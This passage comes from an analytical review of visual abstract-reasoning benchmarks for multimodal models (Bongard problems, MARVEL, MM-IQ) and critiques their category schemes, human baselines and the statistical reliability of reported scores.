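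They also ran a task that involves both meanings of extrapolation. A square moves and changes size smoothly over 20 frames, and the network predicts the next frame from the earlier ones. They trained it on squares 3 to 13 pixels wide and tested it on squares 13 to 31 pixels wide. Its prediction error was about twelve times as large without rescaling as with it.

Extrapolation tests depend on controlling what the network has seen. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) used 100 written characters as pictures and withheld up to 98 of them from training. Even when trained on only two characters, its network learned to distinguish "same" from "different" and was at least 95% accurate on the rest. Nobody can make a comparable claim about a vision-language model without knowing its training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The training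 pictures very likely include squares of every common size and greys of every shade, so there may be no sizes or shades left that fall outside the training range. Researchers can still invent new shapes or combinations of rules, but they can't rule out that the model has seen something similar. A low score in an "extrapolation" category therefore doesn't show that the model fails outside its training range.

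### Odd-one-out

In an odd-one-out item, every panel except one follows the rule, and the solver has to find the exception. Suppose five panels show:

- A: a large black triangle
- B: a large white circle
- C: a small black square
- D: a large grey diamond
- E: a large white square

The answer is C, because the other four panels are large. No color or shape appears in four panels, so there is no competing answer. If B and E were black instead of white, D would be an equally valid answer, as the only panel that isn't black.

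A model can find a valid rule for an odd-one-out puzzle and still get it wrong because the puzzle's maker had another rule in mind. The two computer-generated sets that Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe prevent this by definition. Each item has four to six panels, and all but one share up to three properties out of color, rotation, shape and size. No other group of the same size may share as many properties.

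### Grouping: Bongard problems

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 puzzles in which a rule separates six pictures on the left from six on the right. For example, one left-hand picture might have three black circles and one white circle, and another two black triangles and a white star. The right-hand pictures might include a black circle with two white squares, and a black star with three white triangles. The rule could be "more black shapes than white" if that is true of all six pictures on the left and none on the right. It couldn't be "contains a circle", because the second left-hand picture has none.

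In the original version, the solver has to put the rule into words. In 2022, Małkiński and Mańdziuk knew of no system that had succeeded at this. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave the original puzzles to eight vision-language models. They also tested the models with a list of all 100 solutions to choose from, and then with shorter lists of ten. The numbers below are the puzzles solved by each of five of these models, averaged over three attempts.

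| Model | States the rule | Picks from 100 rules | Picks from 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |

The correct rule was on both lists, so cutting the options to ten improved scores mostly by removing wrong answers. Wüst and colleagues doubt that the higher scores show a better grasp of the concepts, because a model may succeed by elimination. Surprisingly, no model ever solved the puzzle in which the shapes are on the right in one group of pictures and on the left in the other.

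People find these puzzles harder than researchers often suggest. Wüst and colleagues recruited 30 native English speakers online and kept the results of the 20 who finished all three sessions. They solved about 47 of 99 puzzles on average, and the best five averaged about 63. The average for everyone who started would probably be lower, because people who attempted too few puzzles couldn't continue. In 2024, o1 was already near the average person on this test, though well behind the best.

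Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, scored above the average by adding computer programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 puzzles by itself and 51 in their system. There, it proposed several rules for each puzzle and wrote programs to test them on the pictures, with ordinary verbal reasoning as a fallback. For a rule such as "elongated versus compact", the program measures the shapes, and an automatic search finds the cutoff that best separates the two groups.

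They also tested how well Claude could apply a rule by giving it the correct one, along with ten sorted pictures, and asking it to sort the remaining two, so chance was 50%. It was right 97% of the time on rules about size but only 74% on spatial rules. Using programs alone raised the spatial score to 79% but lowered the score for rules about number from 88% to 76%. This is some evidence that the kind of rule matters even within one format, although dividing 100 puzzles into five categories leaves few in each.

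Models may have seen solutions to these famous puzzles in training. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides in the sorting test and found that accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that memorization is not the full explanation. The check is fairly weak, because a model that remembers both halves of a solution can also swap them.

### Newer versions of the grouping task

Instead of asking for the rule, later collections mostly ask whether a new picture follows it, which is easier. Answers are simple to score, but a random guess is right half the time. Bongard-LOGO has 12,000 puzzles with computer-drawn shapes, Bongard-HOI has about 53,000 with photographs of people using objects, and Bongard-OpenWorld has 1,010 with pictures from the web. Collections that link to web pictures also lose some of them over time. When *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) used 200 test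 puzzles from Bongard-OpenWorld, only 44 still had all their pictures.

Bongard-RWR also uses real-world pictures but keeps the open-ended question. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the lowest-scoring person did better than all the tested models combined. Most participants were master's students and other academics, so the result is better evidence about the models of 2024 than about people in general.

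The newest of these collections is Bongard-Forge100k, from *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026). It has 108,797 computer-generated puzzles built from 62 basic rules. Some puzzles combine two rules, such as "more outlined shapes than filled ones" and "the filled shapes are above the others". In these, one group of pictures follows both rules and many pictures in the other group follow only one, so a solver has to find both.

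OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, a much newer model than any above, chose the right rule from a list in 84.1% of the puzzles with new combinations, but stated it correctly in only 5.3%. In the other puzzles, it chose the right rule 68.8% of the time and stated it correctly 21.3% of the time. When Xu and colleagues gave the model a rule in words and had it write a program to draw examples, over 83% of the scenes obeyed the rule. The model could apparently use these rules much more easily than it could find and express them.

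The task may be easier than the 5.3% score suggests. A small language model judged each explanation by comparing it with the registered rule, but 12 pictures can often be separated correctly in more than one way, so the judge may have rejected some correct explanations. It agreed with people in 94% of 400 checked cases, so grading errors alone probably don't explain a gap of almost 80 points. Xu and colleagues give no human baseline, and many people might also miss half of a combined rule.

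The new combinations test generalization only for the small models that Xu and colleagues trained on the other puzzles. GPT-6-Sol received no such training, so both sets were unfamiliar puzzles from the same generator, and it picked the right rule more often in the supposedly harder set. The same labels in a results table can therefore mean different things for different models.

### Do the classes match separate abilities?

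The five-dimension scheme describes benchmarks well. For example, it shows that Bongard's original puzzles and Bongard-LOGO have similar shapes and rules but different target tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But Małkiński and Mańdziuk did not test whether the classes correspond to separate abilities, and the benchmarks in their catalogue are not well suited to finding out. Every benchmark with abstract shapes also has abstract rules, and every one with geometric shapes, except ARC, has explicit rules. If a model does worse on Bongard problems than on matrices, the shapes, the rules or the format could be responsible.

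Wüst and colleagues kept the puzzles the same and changed only the target task, so their results offer a rough test of that dimension. Scores were much higher when models could choose from ten rules, but the order of the eight models hardly changed. Apart from a tie, only Qwen2VL and InternVL 2.5 swapped places. This suggests that choosing a rule and stating it draw on much the same ability, though stating it is harder.

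Training can break this pattern. UniLIP, one of Xu and colleagues' small models, chose the right rule less often than GPT-6-Sol on the new combinations (66.0% against 84.1%) but stated it correctly about three times as often (16.5% against 5.3%). UniLIP was trained to explain rules from the same generator, so it may have learned the expected wording rather than a general skill at finding rules.

There is less evidence about formats. Małkiński and Mańdziuk mention DeepIQ, a system that trained on matrices and could then apply what it had learned to odd-one-out puzzles, which suggests some overlap between the two formats. Campbell and Fiske's check would give clearer evidence if every format used the same rules. Comparing results from KiVA, VOILA and the Bongard collections can't replace that check, because they differ in their pictures, rules and scoring as well as in format.

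## MARVEL: six patterns taken from research on infants' knowledge

MARVEL has 770 items in six categories, which Jiang and colleagues call patterns. They took these patterns from psychological research on what infants know, whereas Carpenter, Just and Shell had found their rules by analyzing an existing test. A fair comparison between formats needs the same kinds of rule in each, and MARVEL comes closer to this than the collections above because most of its patterns appear in several formats.

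### From core knowledge to six patterns

Core knowledge theory, which the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler summarized in 2007, proposes that infants understand the world through a few separate systems and that later reasoning builds on them. Jiang and colleagues name four such systems, which cover objects, number, geometry and agents (beings that pursue goals). They left out agents because goal-directed action does not fit their kind of puzzle, and they split each of the other three into two patterns.

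| Core knowledge | Pattern | Example of a rule | Research cited in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Temporal movement | A dot moves one corner clockwise per panel | How people perceive objects |
| Objects | Spatial relationship | A small shape always overlaps the top left of a large one | When infants of 2.5 months expect an object to be hidden |
| Number | Quantities | Every panel has five shapes | How 6-month-olds tell large numbers apart |
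| Number | Mathematical | The third panel has as many dots as the first two together | Arithmetic in preschool children |
| Geometry | 2D geometry | Every shape is symmetrical | How people find their bearings again |
| Geometry | 3D geometry | A flat diagram folds into a certain cube | Whether people have a separate geometric system for orientation |

Cai and colleagues later extended this scheme to the eight categories of MM-IQ.

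### What the infant research supports

The three broad groups have some support. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of studies in which even infants had a rudimentary knowledge of objects, numbers and space.

The further split into six is harder to justify. Both geometry studies are about orientation in one's surroundings, so neither separates flat figures from solid ones. The arithmetic study tested preschoolers rather than infants. Movement in a puzzle is also only loosely related to the movement infants see. An infant watches an object travel from one place to another, while a solver compares still pictures in which a dot appears in different corners.

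Jiang and colleagues collected the puzzles from websites for people preparing for Chinese civil service exams, not from infant research, and three annotators removed those with unsuitable shapes or patterns. Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original experiments. Their items on object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden thing still exists, show a ball under one of several cups that then change places. They also used different categories, 12 concepts that include understanding what others see and what they want, so research on child development can evidently be categorized in more than one way.

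Even solid evidence about infants would not show that adult puzzle solving divides along the same lines. Systems that are separate in infancy could contribute to one general ability by adulthood. The factor studies of Raven's test tend to support this, though Raven's items cover only part of MARVEL's range. Models' abilities may be organized differently from those of both infants and adults. Li and colleagues tested 230 models and found that scores on advanced abilities did not correlate with scores on the simpler abilities that are supposed to underlie them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact nature of core knowledge is an open question.

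The theory is more useful as a checklist. It gave the MARVEL team a reason to include rules that other benchmarks had neglected, such as 3D geometry, which was missing from all seven benchmarks in their comparison. Including them improves content validity, but it isn't evidence that the six patterns measure six different things.

### Crossing the patterns with five formats

The five formats are:

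- sequence: a row of four to seven panels;
- two-row: two rows of three panels, with the last one missing;
- matrix: a 3-by-3 grid, with the pattern along the rows or down the columns;
- group: two panels and a blank, where only the right option shares the pattern of the two panels;
- reassembling: the unfolded surface of a solid, such as a cube, with four solids to choose from.

For the two-row format, let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be the panels of the top row, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the two given panels of the bottom row, and $x$ the correct option. The correct option satisfies

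$$P(b_1, b_2, x) = P(t_1, t_2, t_3),$$

where $P$ is the pattern that a row follows. In other words, the option has to make the bottom row follow the same pattern as the top row.

One of MARVEL's items combines two rules. Suppose each panel has black shapes on the left and white shapes on the right. The top row has one, two and three black stars, and five, three and two white ones. The number of black stars goes up by one, and the white stars in the first panel equal those in the other two together. The bottom row has one and then two black circles, and four and then three white ones, so the answer is three black circles and one white one. The equation doesn't help a solver find $P$, however. A solver who noticed only that the white stars become fewer might just as well choose two white circles.

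The annotators cut some puzzles into panels and rearranged them to fill the combinations of pattern and format. Jiang and colleagues also made 220 items by hand, each with the rule of an existing item but new shapes. These add less information than 220 independent items would, since someone who finds the rule in the original will probably find it in the copy.

According to the MARVEL paper, every possible combination has at least 45 items, but its other figures contradict this. One experiment used five items from each combination, 95 in total, which implies 19 combinations. With at least 45 items each, those would need at least 855 items, but MARVEL has only 770. The published percentages also imply that 3D geometry has only 20 items, as every score on it is a multiple of 5%.

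### Where format and pattern can't be separated

In MARVEL, 3D geometry is completely confounded with the reassembling format, so their effects can't be separated. Jiang and colleagues designed the format for that pattern alone and used no other format for it. The 3D geometry row in their results by pattern is therefore identical to the reassembling row in their results by format. People solved half of these items, but they may have had trouble with imagining solids or just with an unfamiliar kind of task. Separating these explanations would take new items, such as a sequence of turning cubes or flat pieces that fit together into a flat figure.

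The other patterns and formats overlap much more, though not completely. For instance, mathematical items can't use the group format because their rules compare neighboring panels. People solved 74% of matrix items, 72% of two-row items, 68% of sequences and 58% of group items. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more panels make it easier to check a rule, which is plausible. The lack of mathematical items doesn't explain the low group score, because people solved only 60% of those items and leaving them out should have raised the score. But people solved only 59% of 2D geometry items, so the group score could also be low because the format includes many of them. Scores for each combination of pattern and format would settle this, but the published results give only totals by pattern and by format.

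If 3D geometry is excluded, MARVEL nearly has the design that Campbell and Fiske's check requires. The 2024 models scored too close to chance for the check to work, but models that do well on these items could provide the data.

### Perception questions and the grouped score

A wrong answer may come from misreading the panels or from missing the rule. To tell these apart, Jiang and colleagues added four perception questions to every item. Three ask how many panels there are in the puzzle part, among the options and in total. The fourth has two possible answers and asks about a detail of one option, such as whether a dot is inside or outside a star.

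The grouped score counts an item only if the model answers the puzzle and all four perception questions correctly. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model solves puzzle $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f_i$ and $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, c_{i3}$ do the same for the detail question and the three counts. Over $N$ items, the grouped score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, f_i\, c_{i1}\, c_{i2}\, c_{i3}.$$

A single miscounted panel makes the product zero, so the score is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A low value can result from counting errors alone.

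### The results of 2024

Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the ten models on the puzzles, with 28.8%, ahead of GPT-4o with 27.8%. Chance was 25%, and people averaged 68.9%. Of the 30 people tested, 25 had a master's degree or were PhD students. The item counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pattern | Items | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
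| Temporal movement | 105 | 82.1% | 23.8% | 31.4% |
| Spatial relationship | 120 | 70.4% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| Quantities | 165 | 81.6% | 29.1% | 27.9% |
| Mathematical | 240 | 60.0% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| 2D geometry | 120 | 59.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| 3D geometry | 20 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Some patterns were clearly harder than others for people, but the models' scores reflect little more than guessing. Some models' answers hardly depended on the puzzle. BLIP-2 chose the first option every time, so its score in each category is the share of puzzles whose correct answer is the first option.

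Jiang and colleagues nevertheless interpret some differences between patterns. They report a 12.5-point gap between open and closed models on 3D geometry, or two and a half puzzles out of 20, and suggest that such puzzles are rare in training data. When they gave models worked examples, GPT-4V gained mainly on 3D geometry, where it went from 30% to 35%, or one more puzzle.

In the preprint that Jiang and colleagues released in April 2024, Claude 3 Opus had the best grouped score, about 6%. The final NeurIPS version adds GPT-4o and raises the best score to 12.2%. GPT-4o got all three panel counts right on 62.7% of items, and on 43.8% it also got the detail question right. Most other models scored near chance on the detail questions, while three people averaged 98.7%.

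Jiang and colleagues attribute the low grouped scores to poor perception, but their figures don't fully support this. GPT-4o passed all four perception questions on about 337 items and solved 94 of those puzzles (27.9%), compared with 27.8% of all 770 puzzles. Passing the perception questions made no difference to its chances of solving the puzzle. Either it failed at the reasoning, or the questions cover too little of what a solver has to see. The second explanation has some merit because the detail question concerns only one option, and a matrix item has eight other panels to read.

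Another experiment gives better evidence for a perception problem. For 95 items, the team added a written description of every panel, drafted by GPT-4V and corrected by people. GPT-4V's score rose from 21.1% to 65.3%, close to the human average, and GPT-4o's rose from 23.2% to 58.9%. The open models gained little, and one did worse. However, a good description also makes the reasoning easier, because whoever wrote it has already picked out the feature that matters. In the published example, the panels contain "a circle with a smaller circle inside it", then a square with a smaller square, and so on, which nearly states the rule. Later studies such as VRIQ separate seeing from reasoning in other ways.

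The models also had to pick each item's pattern from a list of the six. GPT-4o did best with 27.5%, against about 17% for random guessing, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that closed models partly understand the patterns. But a model that always picked the most common pattern would have scored 31%. The paper reports no human score on this task, so it is unclear how easily people can tell the six patterns apart.

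### Later scores

In *On Data Synthesis and Post-training for Visual Abstract Reasoning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, on puzzles of this kind. The training data included about 4,000 civil service exam puzzles, with perception questions that people had checked and labeled, and 28,000 computer-generated matrices. After training, the model's score rose from 25.4% to 35.7% on MARVEL's puzzles and from 46.2% to 75.5% on the perception questions. The much larger Qwen-2-VL-72B, without this training, solved 26.8% of the puzzles.

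The training puzzles came from the same kind of exam as MARVEL's. Zhu and colleagues removed any that were in MARVEL, but this filter could miss puzzles that use the same rule with different shapes. Even after this training, the model still performed far below people. It did reach 82.7% on newly generated RAVEN-style matrices, probably because those use a short list of rules that the training covered completely.

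In their results, Step-1V, a closed model, answered 73.8% of the perception questions correctly, almost as many as the trained model, but solved only 26.6% of the puzzles. So by early 2025, a model could do fairly well on MARVEL's perception questions and still do only about as well as guessing on the puzzles. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither set of scores shows what current ones can do.

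The trained model was the first here to score far enough above chance for its results by pattern to be informative. It did best on 2D geometry (42.5%) and worst on spatial relationships (30.0%), whereas people found 2D geometry harder. With 120 items in each pattern, the gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Comparing the quantity and mathematical patterns across the studies is even riskier, because one of the two teams probably swapped the labels. The percentages of Zhu and colleagues fit 240 quantity items and 165 mathematical ones, the reverse of the counts in the original results.

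Another limitation, raised in *Beyond Perception* (2025), is that MARVEL reveals little about the steps between reading the panels and choosing an answer. A model that found the rule in the top row of a two-row item but misapplied it to the bottom row would get the same zero as a model that found no rule.

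## MM-IQ: eight reasoning paradigms and their unequal sizes

In February 2025, Cai and colleagues released MM-IQ, a set of 2,710 items sorted into eight categories they call reasoning paradigms. It is more than three times as large as MARVEL. Each item has four options, so random guessing would average 25%. Mathematics contains over a third of all items, and the two smallest paradigms together contain about 3%.

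### The eight paradigms

Five of the paradigms follow MARVEL's patterns, with quantities and mathematics merged into one. Logical operation, visual instruction and concrete object are additions.

| Paradigm | What puts an item in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical operation | Panels combine by AND, OR or XOR | The third panel keeps only the lines that the first two share |
| Mathematics | A count or a calculation | The panels have three, five and seven line segments, so the next has nine |
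| 2D geometry | A property of flat figures, or flat pieces that fit together | Every figure has exactly one axis of symmetry |
| 3D geometry | Views, sections or foldings of solids | A stack of cubes appears from the side, and the solver picks its top view |
| Visual instruction | A dot, line or arrow marks the part that matters | A dot lies inside a circle and a triangle but outside a square, and the solver picks the figure where a dot could lie in the same way |
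| Temporal movement | Something shifts, turns or flips | A flag turns 45 degrees clockwise from panel to panel |
| Spatial relationship | The parts of a picture have a fixed arrangement | In every panel, two shapes touch along a whole edge |
| Concrete object | The pictures show real things | After a candle, a flashlight and a street lamp, the answer is another thing that gives light |

Cai and colleagues collected the puzzles from public sources, largely Chinese exam material like MARVEL's, and sorted them by hand. They then looked for more puzzles for the paradigms that had few. They also removed duplicates and translated the questions from Chinese into English. The published data include a digital fingerprint of each image file, but these fingerprints match only when files are identical, so they can't detect a copy that someone has redrawn or resized.

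### One item, several paradigms

MM-IQ's definitions mix rules (logical operation), content (concrete object) and cues in the picture (visual instruction), so an item can belong to several paradigms. Suppose four panels show a real key. The key makes a quarter turn from each panel to the next, an arrow points to its teeth, and the number of teeth goes from two to five. This item fits concrete object, visual instruction, temporal movement and mathematics. The distractors determine which of these skills the solver needs. If all four options show the key at the same angle with different numbers of teeth, the solver has to count the teeth. If all four show a key with six teeth, each at a different angle, only the turn matters. A person who labels the item from its panels alone could therefore choose a paradigm that the solver doesn't need.

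The published data have similar cases. One question, which states that a dot and a small circle "move along the route indicated by the arrows", is labeled temporal movement, although arrows are also a typical visual instruction. The label is defensible because these arrows describe a movement rather than just point out a detail. But someone who gave priority to visual cues would have labeled the question differently, with equally good reason.

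The word "temporal" is also a problem because the panels are still pictures that the solver sees all at once, so any movement is an interpretation of the differences between them. When the panels form a row, their reading order can represent time. But one item labeled temporal movement asks the solver to divide six figures into two groups of three, and the figures in a group have no order. The rule could be that each figure contains two copies of a shape, with one copy rotated in one group and mirrored in the other. "Movement" would then mean a relation between two parts of one picture, which is close to what the spatial relationship paradigm covers.

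Some 3D geometry questions include the rule in their wording. In one published example, the solver must choose the option that "matches the top view". Imagining a solid from above may be difficult, but the solver doesn't have to find a hidden rule. Such items test spatial visualization, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of abstract reasoning.

The concrete object paradigm raises the opposite problem, because the rule may depend on facts that are not in the picture. Nothing in the outlines of a candle and a street lamp shows that both give light. Cai and colleagues present IQ testing as a way to measure reasoning separately from "language proficiency, or domain-specific knowledge", but also write that concrete-object items may require additional knowledge. Knowing what a candle does is hardly specialist knowledge, but some objects are common in one country and rare in another.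 The paradigm's score combines items like these with others that may need no such knowledge, for example if the rule is that every vase has a symmetrical outline.

### How much the labels could change

Cai and colleagues give each item one label and report no measure of how often two people would choose the same one. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. With MM-IQ's category sizes, two people who assigned labels at random in the right proportions would agree on about 21% of items. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be about 0.75, which researchers usually consider good.

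Overall kappa could be good even if labelers seriously disagreed about the small paradigms. Two labelers could disagree about every concrete-object item and still agree on more than 98% of the benchmark. Small changes in labeling convention also affect the small paradigms most. Moving ten items with arrows from temporal movement to visual instruction would shrink the first by about 2% and enlarge the second by 22%. A useful check would therefore report agreement for each paradigm or allow multiple labels per item.

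### Working out the sizes

The number of items in each small paradigm can be worked out from the published percentages. Scores on concrete object include 50.00%, 42.11% and 39.47%, which are 19, 16 and 15 out of 38. Scores on visual instruction include 35.56% and 26.67%, which are 16 and 12 out of 45. All the scores on spatial relationship fit 101 items. The larger counts below are less certain. For example, the percentages for 2D geometry fit about 346 items, but subtracting the other paradigms' counts from the total of 2,710 leaves about 408.

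The table also gives scores for people and for the two models with the highest unweighted means. The "guessing range" would contain about 95% of scores if a model guessed at random.

| Paradigm | Items | Guessing range | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 935 | 22–28% | 45.0% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| Temporal movement | about 400 | 21–29% | 55.6% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
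| 3D geometry | about 400 | 21–29% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| 2D geometry | 350–410 | 21–29% | 60.1% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Logical operation | about 385 | 21–29% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| Spatial relationship | 101 | 17–33% | 36.6% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Visual instruction | 45 | 12–38% | 46.7% | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Concrete object | 38 | 11–39% | 65.8% | 42.1% | 50.0% |

Because the overall score counts every item equally, it depends heavily on mathematics, which has 34.5% of the items. A model that solved every mathematics item and guessed on the rest would score

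$$0.345 \times 100\% + 0.655 \times 25\% \approx 50.9\%,$$

almost exactly the human average of 51.3%. By contrast, a model that guessed on everything except concrete object, where it was perfect, would score only about 26%. So a model could match people overall while lacking seven of the eight supposed abilities, or master one of them with almost no effect on its total.

The small paradigms have a different problem, which is noise. For a model that gets half of $n$ items right, the 95% margin of error is about

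$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

With 38 items, the margin of error is 16 percentage points. GPT-4o's 50% on the concrete object paradigm is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 34% to 66%, and the human score is at the top of that range. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 items, roughly the number in the logical operation paradigm.

### How the choice of average changes the leader

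Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 27.49% to 26.87% in the published overall scores, which weight every item equally. Weighting every paradigm equally instead puts GPT-4o ahead by 29.66% to 29.37%.

The order changes because the two models lead in paradigms of different sizes. Claude scored higher in mathematics and visual instruction, GPT-4o scored higher in four paradigms, and they tied in temporal movement and spatial relationship. Claude answered about 35 more mathematics items correctly, which is more than GPT-4o's combined lead in its four paradigms. GPT-4o answered only three more concrete object items correctly, but in the unweighted mean each one counts about 25 times as much as a mathematics item.

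GPT-4o's lead is also extremely fragile. One concrete-object item is worth

$$\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{100}{38} \approx 0.33$$

points in the unweighted mean, and the lead is 0.29. With one fewer correct answer in that paradigm, GPT-4o would fall to 29.33% and Claude would be ahead again. Cai and colleagues took one response per item from each model, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, so a second run could easily have produced that difference.

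Claude's lead in the item-weighted mean is also uncertain. It amounts to about 17 correct answers out of 2,710, and the 95% margin for a difference between two such models is roughly 2.4 points, four times the gap. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Weighting the paradigm scores by the implied sizes gives about 27.1% for Claude, not the published 27.49%, and 26.8% for GPT-4o, which cuts Claude's lead in half.

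Neither average can show which model was better at these puzzles. The open model QVQ-72B-Preview ranked second by the published overall score and fourth by the unweighted mean, but again its scores were not convincingly different from those of its neighbors. A results table with a margin of error beside each score would make this obvious. Reporting scores to two decimal places suggests more precision than the data have.

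### Why scores near chance make a poor profile

Cai and colleagues tested seven models in November 2024. Besides Claude, GPT-4o and QVQ, they included Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL-72B and two small open models, DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. The five larger models scored between 26.4% and 27.5% overall. Those totals are slightly above what guessing would produce on 2,710 items, so the models probably did solve a few puzzles. If a solver either knows the answer or guesses among all four options, the share it knows is

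$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75},$$

where $s$ is its score. For Claude, $k$ is about 3%. A model that knows 3% of the answers can't reveal much about eight separate abilities.

About 33 of the five larger models' 40 paradigm scores lie within the guessing range. Pure guessing would put about 38 there, so the scores still carry a little information about ability. The clearer exceptions include Claude's score on mathematics, Gemini's 31.2% on temporal movement, and the scores of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini on concrete object. The three concrete object scores are harder to attribute to abstract reasoning because that paradigm may require outside knowledge. These models might have been better at recognizing familiar things and recalling facts about them than at finding abstract rules, but the paradigm's 38 items are too few to establish this.

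The profile can be misleading without the guessing ranges. DeepSeek-VL-7B tied with Claude for the best score on visual instruction, at 35.6%, although it scored only 22.2% overall. That score is 16 right answers out of 45, well within the range expected from guessing, so it doesn't show that the small model was especially good at these puzzles.

Cai and colleagues read too much into some differences between paradigms. They call logical operation the hardest paradigm for models because it has the lowest average, 23.7%, and explain that it requires fine-grained comparison and high-level rules such as XOR. This explanation may be right, but the scores can't support it, because random guessing would score 25% and the averages for six of the other seven paradigms are also within three points of that. People, by contrast, did better on logical operation than on any other paradigm except concrete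 object.

Cai and colleagues also report that larger open models outperformed smaller ones, averaging 26.7% at 72 billion parameters and 20.8% at 7 billion. Poor reasoning alone shouldn't push the 7-billion average that far below 25%. The researchers counted a response as wrong if their program found no valid answer letter in it, which could explain part of the deficit. If so, some of the apparent gain from size would come from larger models giving readable answers more often.

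A model's preference for certain answer letters can raise or lower its score. In the first 100 items of the published data, which all test temporal movement, the correct answer is C 29 times and B 20 times. A model that always chose C would score 29% on those items without looking at the pictures, nine points more than one that always chose B. Shuffling the options and repeating the test would remove most of this effect.

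### What the human scores suggest about the items

People solved 51.3% of the items on average. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that MM-IQ is cognitively more complex than the easier puzzle sets they use beside it. The score could also be low because some items have more than one defensible rule, some answer keys are wrong, or the people in the sample had little practice or motivation.

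The human score of 36.6% on spatial relationship is the most suspicious. By the guessing formula above, people would have known the answer to only about 15% of the items. The score is exactly 37 out of 101, and the human scores on concrete object and visual instruction also correspond to whole numbers of items (25 of 38 and 21 of 45). This suggests that each item in the human baseline was marked only as solved or not solved. If so, the margin of error for spatial relationship is about nine points either way, and people would have failed most of the items even at the top of that range.

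The items labelled "spatial relationship" probably differ a good deal between MM-IQ and MARVEL, in difficulty, in quality or in what they test. People solved 70% of them in MARVEL, almost twice the share in MM-IQ, yet human scores on 2D and 3D geometry are nearly the same in both benchmarks. MARVEL's participants were mostly highly educated, but if MM-IQ's participants were simply worse at puzzles, their geometry scores should have been lower too.

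The answers people chose on each item could separate these explanations. If an item is hard but sound, wrong answers should spread over several options, and people who do well on the rest of the test should usually get it right. If most strong solvers choose the same "wrong" option, the item probably has a second valid rule or an incorrect key. For example, the key for a row of overlapping shapes might depend on which shape is in front, while another option continues a regular pattern of left and right. Careful solvers might then choose that other option, and their low score would reflect the item more than their ability.

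Item quality also affects model scores. If a fifth of the items in a paradigm had wrong keys, a perfect solver would reach only about 80%, and a model that agreed with the keys more often than that might have learned patterns specific to the exam. Skilled people may do much better than the human average of 51.3%, so a model that scores above that average may still be behind an expert.

### The analysis of wrong answers

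Cai and colleagues also examined responses by hand to find out why models failed. They took 90 each from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, with 20 from mathematics and 10 from every other paradigm, and sorted the errors into three types:

- incorrect reasoning, in which the model settles on a wrong rule;
- incorrect visual understanding, in which it misdescribes the picture;
- incorrect final answer, in which it gives a wrong letter and no explanation.

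Incorrect reasoning accounted for 32.3% of failures on average. The models tended to apply vague, simple rules, such as figures becoming denser or more complex. In one published example, the number of intersections in the third panel should equal the sum of those in the first two. The model inferred only that the pictures were gaining elements and wrongly chose the most complicated option. The item also illustrates the labeling problem, since a sum suggests mathematics, while laying one panel over another would be a logical operation.

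The same vague rule can also lead to a right answer. In another example, the panels have two, three, four and five points joined by lines, and three of the options have six points. Claude correctly identified that the number of points goes up by one, then picked one of the three because its connections were more complex. The answer was correct and gets full credit for accuracy, even though "more complex" is not a precise rule. If the lines joined every pair of points, a six-point figure would need exactly 15 lines, and a solver who had found this rule could have rejected a figure with 14.

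The third type of error describes how a model responded more than why it was wrong. When a model writes only "B", reviewers cannot tell whether it misread the picture, chose the wrong rule or guessed. Nearly a third of the errors of Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.6-7B were of this type, but none of Claude's were. The shares of the other two types are hard to compare across models because Claude's written explanations gave the reviewers more to find fault with.

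Cai and colleagues then compared accuracy with and without explanations. Qwen2-VL-72B was right 22.5% of the time when it gave only an answer, against 26.9% on average, and they conclude that detailed reasoning helps larger models. But the model determined which responses had explanations, and it may have skipped them on harder puzzles, which would account for the difference. LLaVA-1.6-7B did better when it gave only an answer, at 22.2% against 19.4% on average. To isolate the effect of explanations, a researcher would have to give the model every puzzle twice, once with a request for an explanation and once without.

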